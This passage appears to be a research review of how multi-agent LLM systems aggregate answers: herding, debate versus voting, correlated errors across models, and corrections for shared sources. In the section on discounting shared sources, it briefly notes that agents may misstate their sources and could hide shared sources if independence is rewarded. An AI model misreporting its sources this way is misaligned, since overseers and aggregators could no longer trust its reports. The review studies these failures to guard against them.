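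Hashemi and colleagues used 168,480 agents running on 13 models, with only one model in each market. The songs were newly generated, and the agents read titles and lyrics instead of listening. Each agent picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each model, agents in one market of 1,440 saw nothing about other agents' choices, so its results measure how much each song appeals to that model. In eight other markets of 720 agents each, agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far, with the titles in random order. In eight more, they saw the same counts with the most recommended songs at the top.

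Seeing the counts moved every model's recommendations away from those it made independently. The researchers measured this shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the songs' shares of recommendations are the same in both markets. On average, the divergence was about nine times as large as in the human data when the order was random, and four times as large when the list was ranked. Outcomes also became hard to predict. Among the eight models that didn't reason before answering, a song's share differed between parallel markets by more than twice as much as among people. Outcomes for the five reasoning models were only modestly less predictable than for people.

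The researchers measured the influence of early agents by correlating each song's share among the first 30 agents in a market with its share among all later agents. They also correlated each song's share with its appeal in the independent market.

| Population | Appeal, random order | Appeal, ranked list | First 30 agents, random order | First 30 agents, ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
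| Reasoning models (average) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models (average) | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The choices of the first 30 agents predicted later recommendations better than the choices of 1,440 independent agents did, for 12 of the 13 models when the songs were in random order and for all 13 when they were in a ranked list. If agents had ignored the counts, the larger sample should have been the better predictor. With Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Google model tested, later agents reproduced the early ranking almost perfectly, and the songs' appeal hardly mattered.

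People also corrected early errors over time. In 15 of the 16 human markets where participants saw the counts, downloads matched the songs' appeal better in the second half than in the first. Among the models, the match improved in some markets and worsened in others, and the average change with ranked lists was close to zero. A longer run might still have corrected the models' early errors.

Theory predicts this pattern for naive learners, since each count includes choices that earlier counts influenced. But the pattern doesn't prove double counting. No agent knew how closely other agents' tastes matched its own, so there is no correct weight to compare with the weight it gave their choices. A song could also gain recommendations without changing anyone's opinion of it, because agents read only four songs and were more likely to pick popular ones to read. When agents could read 12 songs,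 recommendations diverged less from independent judgment, although the main patterns remained.

The comparison with people is rough because participants in Music Lab, unlike the models, heard real recordings, downloaded songs instead of recommending them and chose how many to sample. The participants also tended to pick songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, but most of the models didn't. Part of the human response to ranked lists may therefore reflect position rather than popularity. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a qualitative benchmark and call for a matched experiment with people.

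Comparisons between the models are more reliable because they all did the same task. More capable models stayed closer to their independent choices. For ranked lists, the rank correlation between a general intelligence score and divergence from those choices was −0.85. The leading models of late 2026 might therefore herd less on this task. But lower susceptibility didn't guarantee that a market would correct itself.

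### Seeing an answer and being influenced by it

A diagram of who can read whom may overstate how much information a group combines, because an agent may use only a few of the messages it receives. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score each source based on how much a reader sees of it and how central it is in the network. The reader gives nearly all its attention to the highest-scoring source when a setting called attention width is narrow, and divides it about equally among all visible sources when the setting is wide.

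When two agents share all the weight equally, the group's effective number of independent reports is only two, even if every agent starts with an independent and equally precise estimate. Liu and colleagues proved that when attention is narrow enough and almost everyone favours the same source, this number can't exceed eight, whatever the size of the group. Wide attention removes this limit, but well-connected agents can still keep the number low. In the group of 1,000 with a coordinator, for example, it was only about nine.

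They tested the idea with copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. In one task, each of 24 agents held a different clue, and a well-connected agent confidently gave a wrong answer. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. In a 16-agent version of the deduction game Werewolf, the gain was 61 points. When attention was narrow, limiting any one source's influence also helped, raising accuracy on the clue task from 10% to 61% over several rounds.

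The researchers set the attention width by choosing which messages went into each agent's prompt. The results therefore show what happens when agents see little except a confident error, but not how selectively a model reads a long prompt. The collapse disappeared when the researchers removed the source that was wrong, so narrow attention caused the collapse by giving that source too much influence.

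In a separate test with numerical estimates, a weighted average of the agents' first estimates explained 74% of the variation in the group's final estimate. Like the film experiment, this suggests that agents tend to average the numbers they exchange.

### Debate compared with a vote

The debate method that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023 combines several agents' answers and lets the agents discuss them. Voting on the agents' first answers gives the benefit of several answers without discussion, so debate has to do better than that vote to justify the extra rounds.

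In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison with five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, on topics including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table shows average accuracy. All the debates ended with a vote.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds, everyone reads everyone | 73.8% | 69.3% |
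| Three rounds, everyone reads everyone | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds, everyone reads everyone | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Five rounds, agents read only some others | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| Five rounds through a central agent | 66.7% | 56.7% |

On average, no form of debate was as accurate as the simple vote. When every agent read all the others' outputs, accuracy fell as the number of rounds grew. With Qwen, much of the gap between voting and debate comes from the arithmetic questions. When those are excluded, the vote and two rounds of debate both score about 73% with Qwen, but the vote still leads by 2.5 points with Llama.

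In the arithmetic results, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, and the vote was right 99% of the time. Five agents would also reach 99% if each were independently right 81% of the time and their wrong answers all differed, because the right answer would win whenever at least two agents gave it. This suggests that the vote works so well because the agents make different mistakes. After they read one another's answers, they may make the same mistakes, and the vote would lose its advantage.

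Arithmetic accuracy fell to 76% after two rounds of debate and 67% after five. The loss of variety probably doesn't fully explain this drop, since 67% is well below the score of a single agent. Some agents must have switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

The effect of network density was less clear than theory predicts. Letting agents read only some of the others' answers raised Qwen's arithmetic score after five rounds from 67% to 79%, but made little difference to the averages. Hashemi and colleagues describe a clearer result from Han and colleagues, who studied seven agents dealing with misinformation. Denser networks agreed sooner but were more likely to reach a confident wrong consensus. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, the central agent did worst. This fits the theory that having a coordinator gives one agent's errors too much influence, although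 small models may also just be bad at merging answers.

Most of these results come from models with seven or eight billion parameters. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, debate and voting were almost equal. On school mathematics, the vote scored 94.3%, and debates in which all agents read each other's outputs scored 93.7% to 94.0%. When the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, several forms of debate beat the vote on medical questions by one or two points. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks and found that debate didn't consistently beat simpler single-agent methods, even when it used more computation.

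There is less evidence about the models of 2026. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three GPT-5.5 agents judged whether a text supported a claim. All three saw the same text and then read one another's first verdicts and reasons. The second-round arguments were close in meaning to what the agents had already written. Even so, on one of the six datasets, agents were 83.6% accurate when they saw the full first-round discussion and 78.8% accurate when it was hidden. Reading other agents' outputs can therefore help even when it adds no evidence, as it did for people who saw both the draws and other people's guesses. Ji also compared the panel with a single agent, but that agent ran on GPT-5 mini, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of debate.

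### Why more rounds may not help

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which agents count answers. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then sees five answers, including its own, from agents with the same starting weights. On average, three are right and two are wrong. Adding these to its weights gives 9 and 6, so its chance of giving the right answer is still 60%.

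In any one debate, chance moves the agent's probability of giving the right answer away from this average. It rises to 67% if four of the five answers are right and falls to 53% if only two are. Agents then answer according to these new probabilities, so early luck can carry over into later rounds. But good and bad luck balance out across many debates, so the expected probability never changes, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents also stayed roughly flat over the rounds.

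Choi and colleagues describe this updating as Bayesian, which it would be if each answer were a new, independent observation. In a real debate, the answers in later rounds partly repeat earlier ones, so the agents in this model double count. The rule amounts to a weighted average of an agent's old belief and the answers it sees, so the agents' accuracy doesn't change on average.

In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu assume that an agent first forms an idea of what the question is about and what kind of answer fits. For each possible idea, the agent takes the probability it would have assigned without reading other agents' answers and multiplies it by the probability of each answer it has read, given that idea. On the log scale, this adds each answer at full weight, as if the agents had worked independently.

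Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar answers grows, they increasingly outweigh both the other answers and the question itself in shaping the agents' next responses. With enough copies of one model, the idea the agents find most likely after one round almost never changes in the next. If many agents share a misconception, debate tends to settle on it, and the more agents share it, the lower the group's expected accuracy. Adding agents with similar training may not help, because they may have the same misconception.

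A related model in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) predicts that a group suddenly develops a shared bias once conformity passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the agents' initial bias and on how random their answers are. The paper finds such biases in investment advice and when models judge other models' work. Mixing different kinds of agents makes the change more gradual.

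In all these models, apart from how well an answer fits what agents already believe, it has the same influence whether it is right or wrong. Debate could do better if correct answers were more persuasive. To see how much better, Choi and colleagues ran a version in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 83%, compared with 77% for the vote. This version requires the answer key, so no real system could use it. When agents instead kept the majority's answer, or sometimes switched to it, accuracy was higher than in an ordinary debate but still slightly below the vote.

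### What debate does to confidence

Only agents that add up answers should keep growing more certain without new evidence, so changes in confidence could show which kind of model describes the agents better. Testing this requires both stated confidence and accuracy after every round, but most debate experiments report only accuracy.

Ji did record confidence in both rounds. Debate made confidence a slightly better guide to which verdicts were correct. The chance that an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen correct verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 53.5% to 60.6%, where 50% is no better than guessing. But agents were still badly calibrated. When they stated at least 90% confidence, they were right only about 58% of the time, less often than when they stated 60% to 70%.

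Double counting probably doesn't explain all of this overconfidence. An agent's confidence in the second round was strongly correlated (0.69) with its confidence in the first, before it had read the other agents' answers, so much of the overconfidence may have been there from the start. We also can't tell from these figures whether confidence rose on average, as adding predicts.

Poor calibration makes debate less useful because agents can't tell which answers to trust. When two models disagreed in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), their raw confidence scores often didn't show which was right. The paper corrects each model's scores before the other model sees them. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes training agents to state a calibrated confidence from 0 to 10 and to take other agents' scores into account. Neither method shows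 an agent whether two confident answers rest on the same evidence.

### When agents hold different facts

The case for debate is stronger when each agent knows something the others don't. Suppose three agents all read a report whose answer is "no" and which is right 70% of the time. Each also has a private clue that favors "yes" and is right 60% of the time, and all the evidence is independent. An agent that has only the report and its own clue gives "yes" a probability of 39%, so all three vote "no". If they share their clues, the three clues outweigh the report, and the correct probability of "yes" is 59%.

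The table shows what the group would conclude from different exchanges.

| What the agents do | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Average their answers | 39% |
| Add up their answers as independent evidence | 21% |
| Share the report and all three clues, counting each once | 59% |

Adding up the answers counts the report three times. An agent that knew about the overlap could subtract the report twice, but sharing the clues themselves is easier. A vote can't recover the right answer here, no matter how many agents in the same position take part, because they would all vote "no".

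*You All Need to Hear This* (2026) describes a jury whose members vote, after which those who disagree with the result can disclose evidence that the others lack. Each disclosed item joins a public set, so everyone can see what the jury has already heard. The discussion ends when all members agree or when the dissenters have nothing new to disclose.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tested the value of giving agents different facts, using three agents running on GPT-5.4 mini. The agents forecast 250 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with up to 20 documents per question, and 231 questions from the benchmark FutureX. In the main version, all three agents saw the more relevant half of the documents, and each also received a third of the rest. They then shared their arguments and the documents they cited, but not their probabilities.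 The table shows Brier scores (lower is better) before a final adjustment for overconfidence.

| Set-up | Polymarket | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents, ordinary debate | 0.182 | 0.243 |
| Same documents, arguments without probabilities | 0.165 | 0.243 |
| Different documents, arguments without probabilities | 0.165 | 0.221 |
| Always forecasting the overall share of "yes" | 0.178 | 0.229 |

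When all agents had the same documents, one round of ordinary debate removed about three quarters of their disagreement, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. Their forecasts were worse than giving every question the same probability, though choosing that probability would require knowing in advance how often the answer was "yes". When the agents had different documents, they kept more of their disagreement and beat this constant forecast on both sets of questions.

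Li and colleagues credit the different documents for the improvement. But on the Polymarket questions, agents with identical documents did just as well when they couldn't see one another's probabilities (second row of the table). When they could see them, the agents may have moved toward one another's forecasts without having any reason to change their minds. On FutureX, splitting up the documents helped, but hiding the probabilities made no real difference.

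Discussion also contributed less than splitting the documents among the agents. On the Polymarket questions, averaging the first forecasts of agents with different documents, without discussion, gave a score of 0.170. Discussion improved this to 0.165, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. As in Choi and colleagues' experiments, most of the benefit came from combining separate answers. Discussion may still be necessary in cases like the three-clue example, where everyone's first answer is wrong.

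### Losing facts on the way to agreement

Agents that start with different facts don't always pass them on. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided the background of 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news topics into short facts. They gave each agent some of the facts and an initial yes-or-no position. After each of three rounds, a language model checked which facts still appeared in the agents' messages.

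At the start, the agents together had almost all the facts that mattered for the decision. The table shows roughly how many remained after three rounds in which each agent read all the others' outputs.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 | 77% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% | 72% |

Meanwhile, the agents' positions moved closer together. A reader of only the final messages would see more agreement than at the start but less of the evidence for it. That makes double counting harder to avoid, because the reader can no longer tell whether three similar conclusions rest on one fact or several.

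An agent may leave out a fact because it has already shared it, and the fact may still influence its view. But an agent that joins late, or a model that merges only the final answers, can't see facts that appear only in earlier messages. GPT-4.1 agents lost more facts when they passed messages along a chain, which left only 27% on news topics, than when every agent read all the others. So dense networks make double counting more likely, but they can also preserve more of the evidence.

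### When agents can check an argument

Du and colleagues' cube puzzle suits debate because an agent can confirm the answer by multiplying three numbers, no matter which agent proposed it. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) contrasts such tasks with open-ended questions of opinion, which have no reference answer for agents to converge on. According to the paper, even when a question is checkable, a group may follow whichever member sounds most confident instead of the one who is right.

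Choi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B lost the most from debate on arithmetic, even though arithmetic answers are easy to check. Stronger models may do better, but Kawada and Kellis found that models often adopted a wrong answer even after correctly rejecting it in a separate check. An experimenter could test whether agents in a debate check each other's answers by giving them equally confident arguments for right and wrong answers and comparing how often they accept each kind. If they accept both equally often, they are responding to the answers alone, and further rounds give them no reason to become more confident.

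## How dependent models' answers are, and whether an aggregator can correct for it

Agents that never communicate may still share mistakes from their training, so a vote among them can count one error several times. An aggregator could correct for this with information about how dependent the answers are. The available corrections differ mainly in where that information comes from.

### Models that never communicate

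*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, each working alone. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, the average for 349 models was 42%. Random choice would give 13% there, because most questions had ten options.

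Mixing models from different companies doesn't reduce shared errors much. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on errors only 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after adjusting for accuracy. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the difference was 7 points. Accuracy mattered more than company on Helm. In Kim and colleagues' regression, predicted agreement is 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies and 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate.

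Accurate models may be converging on the same misconceptions. But they get few easy questions wrong, so their shared errors come mostly from harder questions, where one wrong option may be especially tempting or the answer key may be wrong. The regression compares pairs of models, not questions, so it can't separate these explanations.

Two models may tend to fail on the same questions, as well as to choose the same wrong option when they both fail. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors are unrelated, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both err, this falls to 96%. If their failures are also correlated at 0.5, it falls to 91%.

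*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures the two parts separately on ten benchmarks. It also scores how differently two models seem to generate their answers. Pairs with higher scores chose the same wrong answer slightly less often (a correlation of about −0.14 after adjusting for capability), so a developer who used this score to choose models that err differently would gain little.

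### What agreement among many models is worth

Studies from 2026 also find high agreement on errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors. They probably contributed, but a vote that counts weak and strong models equally can do worse than the best model even when errors are independent.

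If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, they would all be wrong on about one question in 30 billion. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 frontier models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in another, or about 3% of each. No method that picks one of the models' answers could get those questions right. These counts are small enough that a few mistakes in the answer key would noticeably change the percentages.

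That study also found that all the models failed together on far more questions than a standard statistical model predicted from the average correlation between pairs of models. To match the actual number, the correlation would have to be 0.88 for the first set and 0.64 for the second, well above the averages. The gap remained when the group included only one model per provider. An aggregator that discounts answers by their average correlation may therefore be too confident when all the models agree.

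The correlation between models' numerical errors gives a more direct estimate of what extra answers are worth. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested about 15 small models on rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so by the formula for the effective number, 30 answers from different models are worth 1.65 independent ones. Thirty answers from the same model were typically worth between 1.1 and 1.3. A model's repeated answers varied independently around its typical answer to each question, but averaging them can't remove the error in that typical answer.

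In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among people. At face value, a correlation of 0.77 makes the three forecasts worth about 1.2 independent ones. But a forecast's error is usually the forecast minus the outcome, so chance in the outcome affects every forecaster's error. Two people who correctly give a 50% probability for every coin flip have perfectly correlated errors, though neither has made a mistake. The 0.77 figure therefore probably overstates how many mistakes the models share.

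*Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) attributes correlated errors to overlapping training text and similar training objectives. If this is right, adding more models of the same kind won't remove the correlated errors.

### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Repeated runs of one model on one document should be more dependent still. In Bara's experiment with company memos, coverage fell from 94.0% with one estimate to 26.3% with 32. The experiment measures this dependence and tests corrections for it.

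Each memo gave the revenue of one part of a company directly, that of a second part as a percentage of the first, and that of a third as growth since the previous quarter. In each run, a small model of Anthropic's Haiku class read one memo and estimated total revenue. The average company earned 500, and the memo's total typically differed from the true revenue by about 50. The model's misreading and faulty arithmetic typically added a further error of about 71.

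A formula combined the estimates, so the experiment shows how double counting damages a group's answer but doesn't test whether a language model would double count. With 32 estimates, the formula's 95% interval extended about 30 on either side of its answer, while its typical error was about 84, according to a calculation from Bara's published figures.

Coverage was low because the estimates shared a memo, not because there were many of them. With 16 estimates from one memo, coverage was 40.0%. When each of the 16 estimates came from its own memo, with an independent error, coverage rose to 92.7%.

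Bara's second formula allowed for the shared memo but assumed that the model made a new, unrelated reading error each time. Coverage stayed between 85% and 94%, a large improvement but still too low. The model tended to make the same mistake each time it read the same memo, so averaging 32 estimates cut the variance of the error only from 9,177 to 7,510. Had the errors been unrelated, the variance should have fallen from 7,627 to 2,678.

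Bara used 100 other companies to estimate the correlation between these reading errors at 0.719. A third formula that included this figure kept coverage between 94.0% and 95.3%. The correlated reading errors and the shared error in the memo together imply a correlation of 0.81 between any two estimates, so 32 estimates are worth about 1.2 independent ones. If the model's reading errors had been uncorrelated, the 32 estimates would have been worth 2.8.

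Bara decided to test the third formula after seeing the second one fail, so he calls this result exploratory. It also comes from one small model and one kind of memo, so 0.719 is not a general figure for language models. But the value of 1.2 is close to the results for repeated answers from the same model in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*.

### What an aggregator can't learn from the reports

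Bara's better formulas require knowing which estimates came from the same memo. An aggregator can't always work this out from the reports themselves, as his proof about identical reports showed. In his example, two 70% reports that both say "yes" justify 70% if one is a copy of the other and 84.5% if they are independent. Even the best compromise, 77.2%, is 7.2 percentage points off in each case.

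An aggregator could still be calibrated on average if it knew how common copying was. Suppose half of all pairs of reports are copies. Copies always agree and independent reports sometimes don't, so copies make up 63% of the pairs that agree. The aggregator should then assign a 75.3% probability to an agreeing pair's answer. That is too high for every copied pair and too low for every independent one, but correct on average. The same probability would be miscalibrated in a system where agents copy more or less often.

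Wording can be a clue to copying, and Bara tested a method that uses it. The method represents the meaning of each report's explanation as a list of numbers, groups explanations with similar numbers, and counts each group once. Bara gave it four estimates for each of 200 companies, based either on one shared memo or on four separate memos. Bara replaced the explanations with standard text in similar or different styles but left the estimates unchanged.

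Writing the explanations in different styles raised the number of groups the method found by 1.4 on average. Going from one memo to four raised it by only 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. When four estimates came from one memo, the different styles lowered coverage by 12.5 percentage points. Changing the similarity threshold couldn't solve the problem, because at every setting the method either split at least about 85% of the pairs from the same memo or merged at least about 85% of the pairs from different memos.

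Bara chose the styles to make wording misleading, so these rates don't apply to ordinary reports. A detector can do better if it uses more than general similarity, as the one in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* does by looking for new names and figures. But when the researchers removed copies from real news articles, Llama 3.2 accepted 10 percentage points fewer true claims, because repetition had also made it more likely to accept those.

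### Discounting reports that share a source

A record of where each report came from shows an aggregator which reports to discount but not by how much. *Split the Labor* (2026) proposes grouping reports with the same origin into blocks and weighting each report by 1/[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*], where *k* is the number of reports in the block and *ρ* is the correlation between them. This weight comes from the theory of dependent estimates, and Bara proves that it is exact for equally correlated reports with bell-curve errors. The aggregator would have to estimate *ρ* from questions with known answers. The paper doesn't estimate it or test the rule.

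The anonymous paper *Consensus Is Not Evidence* proposes discounting reports by how much they overlap. Shao and colleagues adapted this discount to their puzzles with six reports from two sources. In these puzzles, each report overlaps fully with two others and counts for a fifth of an independent report. Three agreeing reports from one source therefore count for 0.6 of a report, which is too little, because they should count for one full report even when two of them are copies.

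The table shows each rule's average squared distance from the exact posterior. The first three rows come from Shao and colleagues. The last row is a new calculation for the rule in *Split the Labor*, assuming the aggregator knows the true correlation.

| Rule | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report in full | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Count each source's majority once | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
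| Discount by overlap | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| Discount by known correlation | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

When the correlation is 0 or 0.3, the overlap discount does worse than counting every report in full. But it was designed for documents that only partly overlap, so it may work better on those.

Discounting by the correlation gives good results at every level, though it isn't exact for yes-or-no reports. At a correlation of 0.3, it counts three agreeing reports from one source as 1.9 reports, when the exact figure is 1.7. If the three reports split two to one, it counts them as 0.6 of a report, when the exact figure is 1. A wrong estimate of the correlation would hurt the results more. An aggregator that assumed 0.3 when the reports were copies would count three of them as 1.9 reports instead of one.

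All these rules depend on an accurate record of sources. The system should keep this record itself, because agents' statements about their sources may be false. Kawada and Kellis found that such statements change how much weight models give to evidence even when nothing in the conversation confirms them. Bara points out that if an aggregator rewards independence, agents have a reason to hide their shared sources. Even an accurate record can miss dependence, for instance when two data sets sample the same population or two models learned the same error in training.

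### Training a model to use the record

The experiments with copied reports showed that labels and instructions often have little effect on small models. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, tried training instead, using two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, and artificial yes-or-no puzzles with exact posteriors. Each puzzle listed how often its sources had been right before, and each report stated whether it was a new observation or passed on an earlier one.

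The training compared versions of the same puzzle. When a version only added reports that passed on earlier ones, the model learned to keep its log-odds the same. When a version added a new observation, the model learned to change its log-odds by the Bayesian amount, however often earlier reports had been repeated. For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained other copies of the two models only on the correct probability for individual puzzles.

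| Average error, in log-odds | Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | Qwen3-4B, new training | Phi-4-mini, ordinary training | Phi-4-mini, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change after eight repeated reports (should be 0) | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Error in response to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

A change of 1.01 in log-odds moves a model from 50% to 73% without any new evidence, while a change of 0.09 moves it only to 52%. The new training cut this error by about 90% and the error in response to new evidence by 41% to 44%.

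After the new training, the models distinguished new reports from repeated ones, so they didn't achieve the first improvement by ignoring all further reports. One test compared their responses to two reports with the same author and the same answer, one new and one repeated. The difference between the responses was about 77% of the correct size after the new training, compared with 3% to 7% after ordinary training.

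The remaining error of 0.40 in response to new evidence is large, at about two thirds of the weight of a 65% report. The comparison also favours the new method somewhat, because its models were trained on 13 versions of each puzzle and the others on seven. When Huang and colleagues used starting probabilities and track records that hadn't appeared in training, the new method still improved the models' responses to new evidence, but their stated probabilities were less accurate than after ordinary training. The method assumes that the record of sources is correct, and the experiments don't show whether it works on ordinary text or with larger models.

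### Weighting models by how often they agree

Errors learned in training leave no record of their sources, so an aggregator has to infer which agents share sources. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) proposes reducing each agent's weight so that a group of dependent agents counts for about one vote, however large it is. The paper compares three ways to find such groups: by whether agents have the same base model, often give the same answers, or often make the same errors.

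Looking for shared errors seems the most principled of these methods, since accurate agents will agree on correct answers even if they are independent. But it fails when a dependent group forms the majority. Without an answer key, the aggregator infers that the majority's answers are correct, so the group appears to have made no errors and the aggregator doesn't discount it. The other two methods don't rely on this inference and could still discount a dependent majority.

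Agents with the same base model aren't always the most dependent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference in dependence between models of the same family and other models. Frequent agreement isn't a reliable sign of dependence either. Two independent models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on at least 90% of questions, so a rule that penalizes agreement may discount the best models.

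Reducing a group to one vote can also discard information about accuracy. Suppose three copies of a model that is right 90% of the time answer "yes", and two independent models that are each right 65% of the time answer "no". Even if the copies count only once, as they should, the probability that "yes" is correct is 72%. But if every group has one vote, "no" wins two to one. An aggregator therefore needs estimates of each group's accuracy as well as how dependent its members are, which usually requires some questions with known answers.

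### Comparing reasons instead of counting votes

An aggregator can also examine the agents' arguments and rely less on how many agents support each answer. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined the agents' reasoning into a tree, in which agents share a branch until their reasoning diverges. Another model, the auditor, compares the steps just after each split and chooses the branch with stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on examples with known answers so that it would follow the evidence even when more agents supported the other branch.

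Across four multi-agent systems and four sets of questions, this method was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. An ordinary model acting as judge did about as well as the vote or slightly worse. The auditor helped most when the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right. In those cases, it found the correct answer 65% of the time on school mathematics problems and 82% on competition problems. All the models had between three and eight billion parameters, so the gains may differ for larger ones.

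The method needs the agents' reasoning as well as their answers, and it can do little when every agent has made the same error. The auditor may also share the agents' mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. An auditor that compares single steps may be less prone to this than one that judges final answers, but Yang and colleagues' overall accuracy figures don't measure this effect separately.

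### Sending evidence instead of conclusions

Developers can avoid part of the problem by having agents send the facts behind their answers. Chu and Shen (2026) give an example in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* where agents need to do this. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the shop delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent can only report a 50% chance that they match. No formula can recover the answer from those two probabilities, but the agents can tell whether the connectors match once they exchange the types.

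Chu and Shen tested 60 cases of this kind, with capacity and temperature requirements as well as connectors. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 cases, while sending the specifications to a final model gave the right answer in all 60. The two Qwen models in the test calculated their own probabilities exactly, so the errors came from sending probabilities instead of the specifications.

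In some other tasks, probabilities are enough to correct for shared evidence. In one, three agents each had a sensor reading that was right 70% of the time, and all three saw the same inspection of a machine. The readings were independent given the machine's true state. As in the earlier example of three agents who had read the same report, an aggregator can add the agents' log-odds and subtract twice the log-odds based on the shared evidence alone. This method gave the exact posterior for all 32 combinations of evidence. It requires a separate forecast based only on the shared evidence, which an aggregator can't obtain unless it knows what the agents shared.

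Sending facts creates a different problem, because an agent may not know which ones matter. In Chu and Shen's third task, one agent had a manual of up to 64 entries and another had the error code to look up. With messages limited to 64 tokens, sending as many entries as possible led to the right answer in 74 of 100 cases. When the second agent sent the code first, the two Qwen models were right in all 100. A compact encoding that fitted the whole manual into one message also led to the right answer in all 50 cases tested.

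The final model also has to use the facts correctly. Given a compact manual of 1,024 entries, the larger Qwen model answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and all 25 with a larger reasoning allowance. Google's small Gemma-4-E4B often failed at an earlier step. It left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, so asking first gave it no advantage.

In these tests, each fact had its own identifier, which would let a reader recognize a fact that arrived twice. But identifiers don't prevent several readers from making the same mistake about that fact. The model in Bara's experiment received the original memo every time and still tended to misread it in the same way.
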